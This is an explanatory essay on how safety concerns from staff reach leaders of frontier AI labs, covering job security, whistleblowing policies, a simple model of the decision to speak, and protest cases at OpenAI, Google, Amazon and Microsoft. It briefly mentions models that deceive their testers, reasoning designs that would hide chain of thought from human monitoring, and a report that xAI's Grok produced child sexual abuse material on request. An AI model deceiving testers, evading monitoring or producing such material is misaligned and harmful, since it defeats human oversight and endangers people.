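# Job security, labour organising and how safety concerns reach the leaders of frontier AI labs

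## How a safety concern travels inside an AI lab, and where job security comes in

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff are often the first people to see that a model deceives its testers, or that a customer intends to use it for harm. But the company they would have to contradict pays their salary, grants their shares and in some cases sponsors their visa. Since 2018, workers at these labs and at the technology companies around them have signed petitions, written to boards, tried to form unions and resigned in public. By October 2026, elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

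A worker who voices a safety concern may not make AI development any safer. The concern may never reach lab leadership, meaning the executives, board members and formal safety committees who can delay, change or stop a project. Leaders may also hear it in full and carry on as before. Job security, which covers both how hard it is to dismiss a worker and how much the worker would lose by being dismissed, most directly affects the decision to speak. Its effect on what leaders then decide is much less obvious.

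### The path of a concern

A dispute at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows the full path a safety concern can take inside a lab. The company's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and researchers read this text to find out what a model was trying to do. That summer, some people in the industry were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what happened. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, posted a link to an outside proposal against such designs in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, he and some colleagues had written their own proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide the chain of thought from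 humans. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

The concern therefore reached the top of the company within months, through ordinary conversation, but its effect is less clear. OpenAI's research leaders later agreed that keeping models open to monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but stopped short of making that commitment. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it insisted that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three deny leaking anything. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*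 (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes his warnings were the real cause.

Other concerns stop much earlier, because nobody has had time to notice the problem. According to one anonymous press account collected by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days by April 2025. Insiders said that under the earlier six-month window, some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. AIWI did not ask the companies to respond to these accounts, so they remain allegations, but testers find fewer problems when they have only a few days.

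The next obstacle is the worker's own judgement about whether to say anything. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* describes how employees generally hesitate to tell superiors things that might seem negative or threatening. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes two reasons for silence that look the same from outside. Some people expect nothing to change, and others expect to suffer for speaking up. Protection against dismissal helps only the second group. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) names loyalty, alongside fear of retaliation (punishment for raising a concern), as a reason why insiders may not report misconduct.

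A worwho decides to speak can go to a manager, a safety review, a hotline, the board, a regulator or the press, or start a petition. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) steers safety concerns towards normal research and launch discussions because, it says, resolving them requires a lot of context. Staff may also go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous Integrity Line that Compliance manages, and they may contact outside authorities without telling the company. But the policy lists leaking to the media as an example of misconduct.

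Having a route on paper does little for a worker who does not know or trust it. AIWI interviewed insiders for its 2025 appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, and one of them felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A report can also land with the very manager it concerns. These are a few voices that an advocacy group selected. Still, the internal route matters a good deal: by AIWI's account three-quarters of the people who received awards from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to settle the matter inside. (Award recipients are the successful cases, so the share among all who see wrongdoing may differ.)

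Written policies have improved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because it mentioned a policy on raising concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The following month, OpenAI issued an expanded policy that offers both. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

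The report must then reach someone with authority. At OpenAI, Compliance reviews an escalated safety concern with subject experts. It may pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that makes recommendations on capability levels and safeguards) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the right people have made or are making, and take it no further. Compliance judges this by who is deciding and on what information. A concern can therefore end with Compliance, in line with the policy, without any executive having read it.

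Boards depend on senior managers for much of what they know, which is partly why *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* recommends an independent audit team. Reorganisation can also make it unclear who should receive a concern. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had distributed the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that its research leads in these areas all report to the head of safety.

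The last step is the leaders' decision. They may accept the argument and act, or they may think it wrong. They may also accept it but refuse to act alone, because a rival would build the technology first. Under OpenAI's policy, if a decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is a fair principle for a research organisation, but a leader who has listened politely can also use it as a complete answer to the concern.

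AIWI's review of past cases may overstate how often whistleblowing leads a company to change. All six whistleblowers named in it tried internal channels and later went outside, and in every case the company changed something. But AIWI chose its 22 cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70, and people whose disclosures had no effect seldom become well known. The changes also vary in size. At Microsoft, Shane Jones warned that an image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. The company updated some safety features but kept the product on the market.

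### Exit and voice

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who see their organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to fix it from within by complaining or proposing changes, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay longer, which gives voice more time to work.

The option to leave can either weaken or strengthen internal criticism. When leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needed. But a manager who knows that a critic can leave has a reason to listen. Wiblin relies on this second effect in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, where he argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He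 is an advocate interpreting a track record, and he also acknowledges that many people in the companies simply want to do the right thing, so the effect of the threat to leave has not been measured separately.

In practice people mix the two. Jack Poulson spent about a month at Google asking for clarification about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it in public. A researcher who leaves quietly for a rival sends a much weaker signal, because leadership may assume the move was for money.

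### What job security consists of

Most American employees work at will, meaning that either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A worker who alleges retaliation has to show that the real reason was unlawful, which is difficult when the company puts nothing in writing, as the three dismissed OpenAI researchers say happened to them.

Scarce skills, by contrast, make losing a job less likely and less damaging, because employers are slower to dismiss people who have them and competitors are quicker to hire them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and calls them nearly irreplaceable.

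Labs pay much of their compensation in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo put even his vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company. That equity was worth about $2 million, which AIWI gives as 85% of his family's net worth. Equity can also keep staff quiet without any threat. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff may censor themselves when a launch or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone together.

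A foreign researcher's right to stay in the country may depend on their job, so dismissal can leave them little time to find another sponsor. Reputation also matters in a field where many people have worked together. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought whose co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, roughly the people a future employer would call for a reference. Winning in court does not necessarily repair the harm. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received roughly £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case.

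A famous researcher with citizenship and vested equity can have much more security than a colleague at the next desk who has recently graduated and is on a visa.

### A simple model of the decision to speak

A small inequality brings these pieces together. A worker speaks when

p × B > q × L

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is the value the worker places on that change, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss that retaliation would bring.

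As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher wants her lab to delay a launch for more tests, and would pay $1,000,000 of her own money to secure the delay (B). She thinks speaking up has a 5% chance of securing it (p) and a 10% chance (q) of leading to a loss of $800,000 (L). The expected benefit to her is $50,000 and the expected cost is $80,000, so she keeps quiet. If the other numbers stayed the same, she would speak up once p rose above 8%.

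The table changes p, q and L and leaves B alone.

| Situation (invented numbers) | p | q | L | p × B | q × L | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5% | 10% | $800,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | Silent |
| Rule against unfair dismissal | 5% | 5% | $600,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | Speaks |
| Anonymous channel | 1% | 2% | $800,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 | Silent |
| Union | 7% | 5% | $500,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 | Speaks |
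| Letter with 500 names | 20% | 0.2% | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,600 | Speaks |

A dismissal rule lowers q because it makes firing a critic riskier for the employer. It also lowers L if a court can order compensation, but it doesn't change p.

An anonymous channel reduces q further but may also reduce p. If safety questions need as much context as OpenAI believes, an anonymous report is a poor way to win an argument, although Compliance can reply through the channel without learning who sent it. Some of the risk in q also remains. According to one of AIWI's press accounts, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. Anonymity also gives little protection when only four people know about a test result.

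A union can contest a dismissal and support the person dismissed, which lowers q and L. It raises p only if management has to take its demands seriously. Huang (2023) proposes in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* that leaders' behaviour, personnel practices and institutions such as unions together shape employees' expectation that speaking will work. This theory is a set of propositions, and the size of the effect in an AI lab is unknown.

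The letter looks strongest, since 500 names show leaders how widely staff share the worry, and no lab can easily fire 500 people. The 0.2% in the table assumes that the company singles out one signatory. But the 20% is for the whole letter. Divided equally, each signature adds 0.04 percentage points, worth $400 to our researcher against an expected cost of $1,600. If she counts only her own contribution, she will leave the signing to others. Joint letters therefore need people who value standing with their colleagues, or an organiser who promises to publish only once enough people have signed.

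Because p and q are beliefs, a single dismissal can raise q for everyone who remains, whatever the real reason for it. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid of raising safety concerns, and Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be next. Both have an interest in that interpretation, and OpenAI rejects it, but the inequality depends on what the remaining staff believe. Managers also teach such beliefs over time. According to *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, the practices behind silence at work include routinely failing to act on suggestions and treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions.

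### Two rival expectations

All this suggests that secure workers speak up more, and that stronger protection would bring more warnings to lab leaders. *Speaking up under constraints*, a study of young construction workers, gives this some support, though from a very different trade. The combinations of conditions associated with silence often included job insecurity and an expectation of losing a lot by speaking up. But some insecure workers spoke up readily when they had political skill, control over their work and a sense that speaking up was safe.

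The rival view is that frontier researchers are already secure because they are so scarce, and that their concerns fail because leaders hear them and disagree. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* comes close to this view in arguing that legal protection against dismissal makes little difference for such people. On this view, the model's q and L are already low, and the problem is p. Lowering q further might then produce many more warnings but change hardly any more decisions. The reading list *Employee Voice and Silence* includes a parallel from aviation, a 2021 study by Noort, Reader and Gillespie of cockpit voice recordings, whose title ends with the finding that "Speaking-Up to Power Is Not Enough".

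Balesni's case partly supports both sides. He raised his concern in a channel that included the chief scientist, so a hotline could not have improved his access. The company then dismissed him and two others, so scarcity did not protect their jobs. These two facts are consistent if scarcity protects groups better than individuals, and the argument in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* depends on a dozen or more researchers acting at once. Scarcity also does not protect everyone. In 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material on request, and few people would call annotators irreplaceable.

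Deciding between the two would take evidence on concerns that nobody voiced, which leave little trace. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that asks staff at six labs about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI intends to publish a report on it. Until such figures exist, the well-documented cases will skew towards people who did speak up and will tend to understate fear.

### Concerns about the model and concerns about use

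Balesni worried that the model itself might be unsafe because humans could no longer follow its reasoning. Other workers object to what a customer will do with a system that works as intended. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind who applied machine learning to electricity grids, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she saw the danger in "a specific human choice" and argued that attention to rogue models lets leaders avoid responsibility for decisions people are making now.

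Whether a concern is about the model or its use affects p. When it is about the model, researchers and leaders often share a goal and disagree about the evidence, which an experiment can sometimes settle. Pachocki himself had publicly raised concerns about a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. When the concern is about use, leaders have usually signed a contract already, and no experiment can show whether a lab ought to serve a particular army. Formal channels are also less suited to these objections. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broad enough to include misuse, but a contract that executives approved after due discussion seems to be among the decisions that Compliance may leave alone. Workers who object to how a model is used therefore have more reason to turn to petitions, unions and resignation.

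Some concerns are both technical and ethical, as when engineers doubt that a model is reliable enough for a weapon and also that anyone should build the weapon.

### Questions to put to each case

Cases as different as a petition at Google and a dismissal at OpenAI become comparable once the same questions go to each.

1. Who spoke, how many were they, and how easily could the company have replaced them?
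2. By what route did they speak, and did they try another one before it?
3. Did the concern reach someone who could delay, change or stop the project?
4. What did that person or body then decide differently, and is there evidence that the concern was the reason? Public pressure, a new law or a commercial motive may explain the same decision.
5. Did the change last, or did the company reverse it once attention had moved on?
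6. What happened to the speakers? Of the six named people in AIWI's review, three went on to found organisations that work on AI accountability, one still has a job at the company where the concern arose, and one, Krupski, won in court and could not find work.

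## Employee protest at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 2018 to 2025

Organisers in the technology industry cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 more often than any other case as proof that protest works. IPS Journal draws the same conclusion and counts the tech unions formed since then among the results. Google's leaders conceded less than staff had asked for, however, and in February 2025 they took back their most important promise. Many of the employees who led later protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft lost their jobs.

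### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The first task was to build software to find and label vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. Conger and Cameron made Google's part public in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". According to the Center for Public Integrity, the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. But a former employee told the Center that when colleagues heard the word "drones", they thought of automatic target recognition and then quickly of targeted killing.

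Google had signed the Maven contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, on terms that required both sides' consent for press releases. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes executives' emails from that month. Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took the larger figure to be Google's expected revenue, though Black's sentence could also refer to the whole programme. She linked the deal to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. She also valued Maven because the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud.

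In the same exchange Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the press might describe Google as secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested that Google release it on its own terms, but the company never did. Executives had therefore foreseen the objection, at least as a threat to the company's image, five months before most staff knew about the contract.

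Most employees outside the cloud division learned of Maven in late February 2018, when information about it spread on an internal mailing list. Diane Greene, who ran the division, defended the project at a staff meeting and said it was worth "only" $9 million. The company later held sessions with speakers for and against it. Staff also heard that an update on a policy for the ethical use of machine learning would come within weeks, but they were still waiting in May (Gizmodo, 2018).

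Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it for sensitive military work. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and said the feature would be postponed. Another of Bloomberg's sources recalled that the feature was only reduced in scope. Employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the wider protest.

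In a wider protest, employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull Google out of Maven and announce that it would never build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000 in June, which was about 5% of Google's full-time staff. About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Several of them wrote down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. One wrote that they could no longer in good faith recommend Google as an employer, and so had no reason to stay. Others complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen.

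On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google published its AI Principles on 7 June.

### What moved Google's leaders

The number of signatures does not explain the decision well. Nearly 4,000 people had signed by mid-May, when Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company. The count had hardly risen when Greene announced the decision a little over two weeks later.

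Press coverage fits the timing better. The Intercept published the executives' emails on 31 May, one day before the announcement, exposing the gap between $9 million and $15 million. Android Authority (2018) reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been bad for the company. A week later she admitted in an internal email that she had given the wrong figure. She said she had delayed correcting it because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Leaders may have decided before the emails came out, so the timing alone does not prove that the coverage influenced them. But Li had already identified bad press as the danger in a message the previous September.

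The dozen resignations were a tiny loss in a full-time workforce of about 80,000. They could still have worried managers who had to recruit, since any candidate might share the reasons for leaving. The nine engineers had more direct leverage because they delayed or shrank a product. However, Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult technically and that Google could easily have given the work to others.

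Giving up the contract also cost Google very little. Maven brought in about $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the roughly $111 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had in 2017. Google also avoided breaking an agreement with the Pentagon by letting the contract expire. The decision did put future military business at risk, and Google's leaders were slower to give that up. They kept pursuing JEDI until October 2018, when Google withdrew from the bidding. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract.

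These causes most likely worked together. Employees found out about the project and argued over it, and some of them talked to reporters. The coverage then made a small contract hard to justify keeping. Reporters could cite the number of signatures on the letter and interview employees who had resigned. If that is right, the same letter would probably have achieved much less if the contract had mattered to Google's revenue or if no newspaper had written about it.

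### The AI Principles and their revision

In its 2018 principles, Google listed applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"; and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The principles met only part of the demand in the staff letter, which had asked for a policy against any warfare technology.

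The AI Principles might not have ruled out Maven. Google had always maintained that labelling objects in drone footage was not an offensive use, so it could have argued that the software's main purpose was to save analysts' time. An email obtained by The Intercept (2019) supports this reading. In it, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, explained that an unnamed technology company would take over the work when Google's contract ended and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor, and Walker described the transition as consistent with the AI Principles.

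The protest changed a decision at Google, but the Pentagon still got its software. Maven continued to grow, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became its main contractor. The protest also had an effect that the signatories can hardly have wanted. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that investors and executives in Silicon Valley's growing defence sector often cite it as a turning point for their industry.

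Google returned to large military contracts while the pledge was still in force. In 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme, the successor to JEDI, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025, more than six and a half years after making the pledge, it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue.

Google argued in *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that a global competition for leadership in it was under way, and that democracies should lead. It said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

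There is a reasonable argument for the new wording, because a rule written for a few specialised research projects may be a poor fit for a technology that billions of people use, and a case-by-case test can take account of more facts. But employees lose a fixed standard to hold their leaders to. In 2018 an engineer could point to a sentence and say that a project broke it, whereas now the engineer has to dispute how executives weighed benefits and risks, often without seeing the contract. When Tiku and De Vynck asked about the company's policies on weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions.

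The staff reaction to Google dropping its promise on AI weapons was visible but small. Several employees posted their dismay on Memegen, the company's internal message board (Langley, 2025, *Google employees respond after company drops its promise on AI weapons*). In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, despite a letter with about a thousand signatures.

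### The walkout and the dismissals of 2019

The largest protest at Google was about how the company treated its own staff. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a senior executive, a $90 million exit package even though it had found an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegations. On 1 November more than 20,000 employees walked out, according to *Google Overhauls Sexual Misconduct Policy After Employee Walkout* (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018).

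The organisers' first demand was an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends a worker's complaint to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Within a week, Google dropped the requirement for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. In February 2019 it made arbitration optional in other disputes too, for all full-time employees (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The organisers had asked for this to cover temporary workers and contractors as well. Google did not agree to their demand for an employee representative on the board, which would have given staff a permanent route to decision-makers.

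The arbitration reform has outlasted the weapons pledge, partly because of a federal law. Since March 2022, that law has allowed workers in the United States to take claims of sexual harassment and assault to court even if their contracts require arbitration, so Google could not restore its old rule for those claims.

Two of the organisers soon said that Google was punishing them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said that her managers had told her she would be demoted and lose half her team, and that they reversed this only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker said that Google had told her to give up her work at the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI that she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating against either woman. Both had left the company by the end of July 2019.

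Google was meanwhile making internal protest harder. In August 2019 it issued guidelines that discouraged staff from spending work time arguing about politics. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google had learnt from that episode. She said it had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which makes it harder for employees to organise now. Most staff had first heard about Maven through those lists.

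In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Some of them had campaigned against the company's work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google accused them of breaking its data-security rules by searching for and sharing material outside their jobs. They replied that the documents had been open to all staff. The following month Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. The notice appeared whenever they visited the website of a consultancy Google had hired, which was known for helping employers resist unions. Google said she had misused a security tool.

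In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law in private companies, issued a complaint, which is an accusation that a judge must then test. The board's lawyers alleged that Google had broken the law by monitoring and questioning workers and by dismissing Berland and Spiers, and in 2021 they widened the case to cover the other three. During the proceedings, a judge ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, an internal campaign to turn employees against unions. The dispute ended in private settlements, so no ruling established whether Google had punished these people for organising or for the security breaches it described.

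### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Unlike the protests over Maven and the border agency, which were about how customers would use Google's technology, Timnit Gebru's dispute with the company in 2020 was about the technology itself. That makes it the nearest forerunner of the safety disputes at today's frontier labs. Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, which were then fairly new. They argued that such models use a great deal of energy, learn from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and reproduce the prejudices in that text in fluent language that readers may mistake for understanding.

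Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including that the company tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google refused. She also sent a message to an internal group for women in research, criticising the company's record on diversity and suggesting that colleagues stop putting effort into improving it.

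Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned. Google treated her conditions as an offer to resign and accepted it with immediate effect in early December 2020, citing her message to the group as conduct it did not expect of a manager. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Several colleagues responded that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. If they were right, Dean's procedural objection would look like a pretext, though his criticism of the paper's scientific quality might still stand.

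About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in protest. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, and he promised a review. Google did not publish the findings, but it announced new procedures for certain employees' departures.

Mitchell had meanwhile used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and the treatment of Gebru. Both statements can be true, which makes the case hard to judge from outside.

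The paper reached research managers who could act on it. They read it closely enough to object to its argument and ruled against it, and Google went on to build much larger language models. Scarce skills did not save either woman's job, but they did limit the loss. Within a year Mitchell had joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Gebru had founded her own research institute. The wider effect on p and q, in the previous section's model, is easier to guess than to measure. Google's research staff had seen a prominent critic of language models lose her job in a dispute that began with a paper.

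### The Alphabet Workers Union

Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies collective action among tech workers, says their organising changed after about 2019. She explains in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) that most of those who had protested over social issues had been punished or ignored. They concluded that their employers did not share their goals, and turned to their own working conditions and to unions.

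The Alphabet Workers Union went public in January 2021 with a little over 200 members and the backing of the Communications Workers of America, a large national union. Google has not recognised it as the body that bargains for its staff, and the union did not ask the labour board to hold a company-wide election that might have forced Google to do so. One advantage of operating without recognition is that anyone at Alphabet can join, from senior engineers to contractors in data centres, without waiting for a majority. But the company has no duty to negotiate with the union, which cannot sign a contract that limits dismissals.

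The union can still help individual workers. In early 2021 a staffing firm suspended Shannon Wait, a contract worker at a Google data centre in South Carolina, after a dispute partly over her public support for the union. The union filed charges with the labour board, and Wait got her job back. The settlement also required a notice telling workers they were free to discuss their pay.

A recognised union did not always give contractors more security. In April 2023 a group who worked on YouTube Music through Cognizant, an outsourcing company, voted 41 to 0 to join the same union. The labour board held that Google was their joint employer and had to bargain with them, but Google disputed this and refused. Early in 2024, before any bargaining took place, Google let its contract with Cognizant end and the workers lost their jobs. Google said the contract had simply expired.

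By 2026 the union had made job security its main campaign. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that the union wants Google to offer voluntary exit packages before forcing anyone out, end quotas for performance ratings, and protect workers on visas. Google offered voluntary packages in several divisions in 2025, after a petition organised by the union, although a company cutting costs has its own reasons to prefer volunteers. Freedman presented secure jobs as a first step, after which the union could make "more powerful demands". This is close to the theory that this section's cases test, but the union has not yet made those demands.

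### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Employees who feared that the Israeli army would use the services against Palestinians organised against the contract under the name No Tech for Apartheid.

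HR NEWS reviews earlier reporting and shows that the public evidence is uneven. TIME saw a draft contract under which Google billed Israel's Ministry of Defense more than $1 million for helping it expand its secure entry point to Google Cloud. But the draft was unsigned, and TIME found no evidence that the army used Google's cloud to choose targets. The Intercept later published a warning that a Google lawyer had written in December 2020. The lawyer wrote that if Google won the contract, it would have to accept non-negotiable terms that favoured the government and would have almost no ability to sue over uses the contract permitted. Google's leaders therefore had this warning before the company submitted its bid.

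On 16 April 2024 workers held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more in the days after. The organisers put the total at about 50, while Google confirmed the further dismissals but not the number. A spokesperson said that every dismissed person had been "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings". Some of the workers replied that many of the 50 had never entered the offices that day. They complained to the labour board at the end of April, and no outcome has become public.

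Google kept the contract, unlike Maven six years earlier. The protesters' tactics explain only part of the difference. Maven was small and about to expire, while Nimbus ran for years, was worth perhaps 80 times as much to its two suppliers together, and gave Google little legal room to restrict the customer. The labour market had also changed. Laura Nolan attributes much of the staff's lost influence to lay-offs, cost-cutting and a belief among executives that AI might replace engineers.

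### Amazon: a settlement without reinstatement

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa were designers at Amazon and leaders of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. In 2019 more than 8,700 of their colleagues signed a letter asking Jeff Bezos for a plan to cut the company's emissions, and the group announced a walkout for 20 September. The day before the walkout, Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net-zero carbon by 2040. The timing suggests that the walkout at least hurried the announcement. Amazon has kept that target, though in 2023 it dropped a related one for its deliveries.

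In the spring of 2020 the two women turned to the safety of warehouse workers during the pandemic. They circulated a petition and invited office staff to an online meeting where warehouse workers would speak. Amazon dismissed them on 10 April, before the meeting, saying that they had repeatedly broken internal policies and that the right to criticise working conditions does not give anyone immunity from company rules. Tim Bray, a vice-president and one of Amazon's most senior engineers, resigned over the dismissals after first raising his objections internally. He estimated that leaving would cost him more than a million dollars.

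The labour board found in April 2021 that the complaint had merit. Amazon settled that September, seventeen months after the dismissals, on the day the hearing was due to begin. It agreed to pay Cunningham and Costa their lost wages and to post notices telling staff that it cannot dismiss them for organising. The two women did not return to their jobs. The settlement compensated them for much of what they had lost, but Amazon had removed two effective organisers while they were bringing office and warehouse workers together.

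Amazon employees had also raised a concern about AI in 2018, when about 450 of them wrote to ask the company to stop selling Rekognition, its facial-recognition software, to the police. Amazon kept selling it. In June 2020, during the national protests over the killing of George Floyd, the company announced a one-year halt to police use, which it later extended indefinitely. The workers eventually got most of what they had asked for, but this came two years later and under enormous outside pressure, so little of the change can be attributed to their letter.

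### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's leaders had already turned down a similar request in 2019, when employees objected to a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies.

The later protests, under the name No Azure for Apartheid, opposed the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 two engineers, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted executives at the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad and told her she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager. Agrawal had already given notice, and the company ended her employment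 at once. The next month staff discovered that Microsoft was blocking internal emails that contained words such as "Gaza" and "genocide". The company said the measure was aimed at mass political messages.

In May 2025, Microsoft reported that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers.

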